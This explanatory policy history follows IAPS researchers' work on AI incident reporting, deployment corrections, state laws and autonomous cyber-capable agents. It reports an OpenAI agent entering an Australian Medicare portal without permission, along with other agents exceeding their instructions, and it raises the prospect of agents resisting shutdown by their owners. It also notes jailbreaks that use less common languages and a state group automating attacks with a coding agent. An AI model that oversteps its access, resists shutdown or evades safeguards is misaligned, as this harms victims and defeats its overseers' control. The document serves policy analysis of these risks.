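The administration published the plan in July 2025. It called for the government to build AI into the incident-response procedures that public and private teams already use. It directed NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and technical equipment, such as "fly-away kits" that a team can take to the site of an incident. It also called for updates to CISA's response playbooks and a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats. IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* lists the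 federal response to incidents among several IAPS priorities that appeared in the plan, though the overlap does not show that IAPS's comment led to their inclusion.

Kraprayoon's contribution to IAPS's collection of staff responses was about defence. He welcomed a virtual proving ground where the Defense Department would test AI and autonomous systems. He wanted it to include test environments built for frontier AI, which he said did not exist, and formal channels for outside experts to supplement the vendors' own evaluations. His colleague Christopher Covino wrote the comment on incident response, calling the plan's measures "a strong start". Covino thought the plan still needed a way to coordinate agencies when an AI incident affects several economic sectors at once, and again suggested REACT.

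Progress was slow, and in May 2026, ten months after the plan, NIST and CAISI had working definitions, which Raunak and Cihon presented at a workshop (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The definitions separated attacks on an AI system, such as theft of its weights, from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. NIST and CAISI intended to start separate work on each. Existing cybersecurity practice covers much of the first category, because the responders are protecting a computer system. It offers less guidance for cases where the AI system is itself the intruder.

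### Responding after a model's release

Kraprayoon's colleagues began working on that question before the early warning system existed. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. Kraprayoon is not an author of the paper, but he co-wrote the February 2024 comment to NIST that endorsed its central idea.

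The developer has five kinds of correction available. It can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, switch off some of its abilities, forbid particular uses, or shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues set these within a process of four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The company decides which events will trigger a response and who has the authority to act, and warns customers that it may restrict the service.
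2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch how people use the model and refer worrying cases to those who can decide.
3. **Execution.** The company applies a correction, tells the authorities and customers, and moves essential services to a backup.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** It repairs the model, restores service and revises its plans.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. This makes it practical to run the model as an agent, and journalists later discover that political groups have used such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. After several months of identifying the attackers and adding safeguards, it lifts the limit again.

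The example shows why preparation comes first. If hospitals and power companies rely on a model, a sudden shutdown could itself do harm, and a company that has no list of essential customers may hesitate too long. A company may also be reluctant to withdraw its model because it could lose customers to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues state at the outset that the framework works only while the developer controls access, so it offers almost nothing once anyone can download the weights.

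*From Crisis to Control*, an essay in Tech Policy Press (2024), applied the same four stages to a cyberattack on essential services. It describes the IAPS researchers in the third person and does not carry Kraprayoon's name. Its most useful addition was the finding that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic promised to develop procedures for such cases but gave no further details.

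### State laws and the White House accord

By December 2026, the clearest reporting duties in the United States were in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

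These rules mostly require incident reports, and they define incidents narrowly. SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 also makes large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are closer to capability reports, but the country's specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons work elsewhere.

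Some researchers would set a shorter reporting deadline and define incidents more broadly. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" explaining why each frontier system is safe before they release it publicly. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Companies would report far more events under this rule, including many that cause no harm.

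At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its general term for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could supply some of the outside scrutiny that Kraprayoon has asked for since 2024, but how much will depend on who chooses their tests and who sees the results.

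### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

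IAPS lists nothing by Kraprayoon on the breach. The following comparison of what capability reports and incident reports could each have changed uses his distinction between the two, but the comparison is not his.

A capability report could have helped before June if OpenAI's tests had shown that the agent could enter protected systems and sometimes did so without permission. OpenAI might then have restricted the agent's internet access, and CISA might have warned allied governments to check their public portals. But the report would not have named the Medicare portal, because nobody knew the agent would go there. Governments already knew from Claude Mythos Preview that models could find and exploit software flaws, so the useful new information would have been about the agent's behaviour, above all how often it exceeded its instructions.

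An incident report could have shortened the delay, though it could not have prevented the breach. If OpenAI had discovered the breach by 30 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 3 July and a 15-day deadline by 15 July. Even the later date is almost seven weeks before September, and Australian officials could have used that time to secure the portal, find out which records the agent had reached and tell the people affected. If OpenAI noticed the breach only in September, a reporting deadline would have made no difference, and the failure was in the monitoring that O'Brien and colleagues place second in their framework.

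The current state laws might not have required a report even if OpenAI had known immediately. The New York law was not yet in force. A breach with minor effects and no deaths or injuries would probably not meet California's definition, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The 24-hour proposal would have covered the breach if OpenAI's national security case had claimed that the agent would stay out of systems it had no permission to enter. A report under California's law would have gone to the state rather than to Australia, and state officials would then have had to pass it on.

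## Preparing for AI agents and autonomous cyberattacks, 2025 to 2026

Kraprayoon had been working on AI agents for more than a year when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. An agent is an AI system that can pursue a goal with little or no instruction about how to reach it, often by using other software. Officials would use the early warning system to learn what a new model could do. Most of his publications since 2025 are about preparing for what happens once many people, including attackers, use such models as agents.

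### The Field Guide

The earliest of them is IAPS's *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide from April 2025. Agents were still weak at the time. In tests by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, they did about as well as people on half-hour tasks but completed fewer than 20% of those that take a person an hour or more. The guide nevertheless warned that governance was falling behind, and sorted the risks into four groups:

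- malicious use, such as automated cyberattacks;
- accidents, from simple errors to people losing the ability to correct or stop an agent;
- security weaknesses, such as an attacker tampering with an agent's memory;
- wider effects on society, including job losses and concentration of power.

It also sorted possible remedies into five classes. For a hypothetical agent that orders a hospital's supplies, alignment means making the agent pursue what the hospital actually wants. Control might include a spending limit and a way to shut the agent down, and visibility might include a log of its orders. Security and robustness would protect the agent from a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice. Societal integration includes laws on who pays when the agent causes harm.

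The guide recommends little for governments specifically, beyond adapting existing laws and joining companies and researchers in testing these ideas, most of which existed only in theory. Unlike the 2024 memo to Congress, it does not assign the work to an agency or propose a budget. In August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) listed the guide as reputable guidance, alongside documents from Singapore's government and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, but still described governing even a single agent as an unsolved problem.

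### Differential access

A developer that makes its model refuse every request for a dual-use skill also deprives defenders of help. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which IAPS lists among Kraprayoon's publications, instead recommends differential access, in which defenders get earlier or fuller access than others to AI models with strong cyber capabilities.

The developer first rates the model's cyber skills, for example on a British scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of well-resourced state hackers). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. The developer then considers how securely each defender could use the model and how much damage an attack on that defender would do. The result points to one of three approaches.

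Promote Access suits low-risk capabilities. The developer might give start-ups and established security firms early access and financial incentives to build products for critical infrastructure, such as software that finds badly configured equipment.

Under Manage Access, which suits medium risks, users get different versions of the model. Vetted security researchers could ask their version to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that a flaw is real and get it fixed. The developer would monitor their use, and the public version would refuse the same request.

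Deny by Default applies to the most dangerous capabilities, and only a few defenders get access. In the paper's example, a government runs the model itself and uses it to carry out test attacks on other organisations' systems. The organisations learn where they are weak without handling the model.

Tighter access reduces misuse, but it also leaves more defenders without help if a hostile state steals the model or builds its own. The paper calls this an "offensive overhang". Those left out would often be schools, water utilities and hospitals, which are frequent targets and have little money for security. As a partial solution, the paper proposes favouring defenders whose work protects others, such as companies that supply widely used software.

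Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was close to this plan. One of the paper's examples of a capability that would justify Deny by Default was finding and exploiting flaws too fast for the existing disclosure process. Anthropic reported much the same problem about a year later.

### The March 2026 report on autonomous attackers

In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues describe AI agents (HACCAs) that could run a whole cyber campaign at the level of a top criminal or state group without continuous human direction. IAPS's web page for the report does not name Kraprayoon as a co-author, but IAPS lists the report among his publications, and he and Shaun Ee wrote about it as their own work in *When AI Runs the Operations*, published in Just Security.

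The article sets the threshold at operations that now need "roughly tens of experienced hackers" for several months and at least $1 million. The full report sets a slightly lower minimum of about ten hackers and up to $1 million, taken from a scale by the think tank RAND. At the top of that scale, a leading state can spend $1 billion and use 1,000 people on one operation. Ten hackers are enough for a serious attack, as criminals at about that level showed in 2021 when they disrupted Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel supplier.

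The main evidence was a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work. People still did the rest, so the operation fell short of the threshold. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* described it as apparently the first publicly known case of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets, though the extent of the damage was not publicly known. Irregular, an AI security firm, also found that leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking challenges rose from near zero in mid-2025 to 60% by late autumn.

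The forecast extends two trends in the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. METR put the figure for software tasks at 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute put it at 1 hour 20 minutes for cyber tasks in about mid-2025, doubling every eight months. IAPS took a month of human work, about 192 hours, as a rough substitute for a full campaign:

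Software: log₂(192 ÷ 6.57) ≈ 4.9 doublings × 7 months ≈ 34 months, or late 2028

Cyber: log₂(192 ÷ 1.33) ≈ 7.2 doublings × 8 months ≈ 57 months, or spring 2030

The report calls this result a "suggestive sketch", and it is sensitive to the required success rate. If a model has to succeed 80% of the time, the December 2025 figure for software drops to 55 minutes, and the same calculation gives mid-2030 instead of late 2028. High reliability matters most when one mistake would expose the whole operation. For tasks that attackers can easily repeat, such as writing an exploit, an occasional success may be enough.

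Later evidence gives no reason to push the dates back. On the software trend, models should handle tasks of about 22 hours by December 2026, and the best models now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kraprayoon and Brianna Rosen, IAPS's research director for frontier security, noted in their April Foreign Affairs article, *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), that Mythos Preview had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the Medicare breach in June, an agent entered a real government system. But neither case was a months-long campaign in which an agent kept itself running while defenders tried to remove it. Models seem to be gaining the skills needed to break in earlier than expected, but the date for a complete autonomous attacker is still a guess.

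It is also unclear whether such agents would favour attackers for long. Kraprayoon and Ee say attackers already find and exploit flaws faster than defenders repair them, and expect agents to make this worse. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* agrees that attackers will have opportunities in the short term, but expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually. Both could be right, and a hospital that cannot afford the new defences would gain little from that advantage.

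The report also considers two unlikely but extreme risks. One is nuclear escalation. An operation could spread further than planned, or a government could mistake it for an attack on its nuclear command systems, and there might be little time to find out what had happened. The other is operators losing control of an agent because of a design flaw, sabotage or its interactions with other agents. An agent built to survive an enemy's attempts to remove it might also resist shutdown by its owners. Ee and his co-authors consider this unlikely with early systems.

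### Seven recommendations

The recommendations come under three goals:

- **Understanding the threat.** Governments should (1) track and forecast who could obtain such agents and when, and (2) agree with industry on how to report and respond to security incidents involving autonomous systems.
- **Defending against it.** They should (3) fund research on defences that the market neglects, (4) strengthen critical services, and (5) make it harder for attackers to obtain models, computing power and money.
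- **Responsible state use.** They should (6) set legal and policy limits on their own use of such agents, and (7) fund research on keeping the agents under control.

The report's second recommendation, which continues the 2024 work, is a clearinghouse to connect incidents that any single company would see as unrelated. The report leaves open who should run it. Its examples of possible hosts include NIST and the Frontier Model Forum, but not BIS, which the 2024 memo proposed.

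To track the threat, Kraprayoon and Ee want tests that resemble real multi-stage attacks. They would keep the test procedures private or share them only with people who have security clearance, because anyone who trains a model to do well on such a test is also training it to attack. But this secrecy would let fewer outsiders check the results. In its 2024 advice to NIST, IAPS wanted independent evaluators to help choose the methods, and under these restrictions some of them would need clearance to do so.

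Kraprayoon and Ee argue that poorer defenders need help because companies have little reason to design products for customers who cannot pay. Free tools do not always help either. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used piece of open-source software, stopped paying for reports of flaws after people flooded them with low-quality ones written by AI. Kraprayoon and Ee therefore want research on less glamorous tools, such as software that tracks an organisation's equipment and shows its staff which patches to install first.

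Kraprayoon and Ee want the executive branch to explicitly approve high-risk offensive operations after a written risk assessment, as US rules already require for covert action. The full report explains that the law alone is not enough, because the international law that requires states to distinguish military from civilian targets in armed conflict does not cover intelligence operations. Where that law does apply, using an agent that is likely to escape control might break it. Approval makes an identifiable official responsible for the decision to launch. After the launch, however, the agent may make thousands of decisions faster than anyone can review them. Recommendation 7 is meant to deal with this, although they admit that technical safeguards may be unreliable in agents designed to defeat safeguards.

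They propose that states promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems and confirm that existing norms protecting civilians and critical infrastructure apply. They do not propose a ban, because states have strong reasons to build the agents and earlier attempts at cyber arms control achieved little. A supporter of a ban could reply that the same incentives will undermine these narrower promises, which also would not restrain criminals. The promise about nuclear systems is probably the easiest to keep, since an accident there would endanger the attacker too.

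### Who would do the work

The Foreign Affairs article focuses more on whether the government has enough staff for this work. According to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, a short notice of the article, Rosen and Kraprayoon want governments to restore "critical institutional capacity" as well as build defences and agree on norms. Lara Translate's summary of *Cyberwar's New Frontier* gives CISA's staff losses as the example. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the president's next budget would cut up to 766 more jobs there. CISA's acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people, which would make up for only part of the losses.

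Two later IAPS reports divide the work between government and industry. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, proposes that AI model providers report malicious agents in a standard format and join cloud providers in an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where they would compare what they see and shut down attacks together. Attackers often depend on these companies' services, so the companies may notice an attack before the victim does. IAPS also wants the federal government to support pilot projects that use AI to test the defences of public utilities and hospitals with trial attacks, though the utilities and hospitals would still have to fix whatever the tests found.

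### The June 2026 executive order

Parts of this programme were already becoming policy. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien explained the 2 June order and collected comments from IAPS staff, including two from Kraprayoon. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, check them, and decide which patches to distribute first.

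The order also created a voluntary process for frontier developers. Agencies would write a classified test of cyber skills, and the head of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer could then give the government early access, and officials would help choose which trusted partners got access next, which is a form of differential access.

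The clearinghouse does only a small part of what the 2024 coordinator would have done. It handles vulnerability reports, so a report that a model can design a dangerous virus would be outside its scope. The voluntary process is closer to capability reporting, but it covers only cyber skills and companies can decline to take part. Responsibility is also split among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, whereas the coordinator was supposed to give companies one place to send reports.

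Kraprayoon welcomed the plan to give critical infrastructure operators access to models but said "access alone won’t make defenders more secure". Hospitals with small security teams would need tools that fit their existing work, technical staff to help install them, and realistic trials. He also asked for federal support for small defence contractors, which make up roughly 80% of the industry's firms and which Chinese hackers have used to get into larger ones.

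The order gives officials considerable discretion. Rosen noted that it did not explain what would make a model "covered" or how much of the reasoning would become public, and she called for a balance between secrecy, transparency and congressional oversight. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, which made fears of overreach more concrete. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the restriction effectively disabled the models for all customers and showed how abruptly a government acting alone could change who has access. After that, a developer might reasonably doubt that a voluntary process would remain voluntary.

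Other IAPS researchers thought the order did too little. Theo Bearman wanted it to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks, give independent evaluators a role, and say what companies must do about the government's findings before release. Joe O'Brien wanted it to include models that companies use only internally. A law with public criteria could address some complaints from both sides, because it would limit officials' discretion while making companies' duties binding. Rosen and O'Brien also called for targeted legislation.

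### Southeast Asia

The June order leaves the choice of trusted partners to American companies and officials, although other countries use the same software and face the same attackers. Kraprayoon had already written about countries with little say in such decisions. In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) pointed out that Thailand and Vietnam were absent from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. They argued that leaving Southeast Asia out was also bad for richer countries. Users anywhere can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a less common language, such as Thai. Criminal groups in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos also run scam centres that target people abroad, and Americans lost an estimated $3.5 billion to such networks in 2023.

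In that article, Ee and Kraprayoon mostly asked Western governments and companies to work with the region, for example by testing safeguards in local languages and providing computing power for research. In a later interview with GovInsider, which BIIA republished as *Southeast Asia’s AI edge lies in reading diverse risks*, Kraprayoon focused more on what the countries could do themselves. He said they may be more exposed to AI-enabled attacks because their basic cybersecurity is often weaker, and that a single country's concerns carry little weight. He argued that the members of ASEAN, the regional association, would have more influence if they bargained collectively, because of their large shared market.

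ASEAN's members would first have to agree on what to ask for, which will be hard because they differ widely in wealth and preparedness for cyberattacks. They can start with the ASEAN AI Safety Network, whose creation Malaysia led while it chaired the association. A shared market should give them some influence over companies that want to sell there, but less over American officials deciding who gets a dangerous model first.
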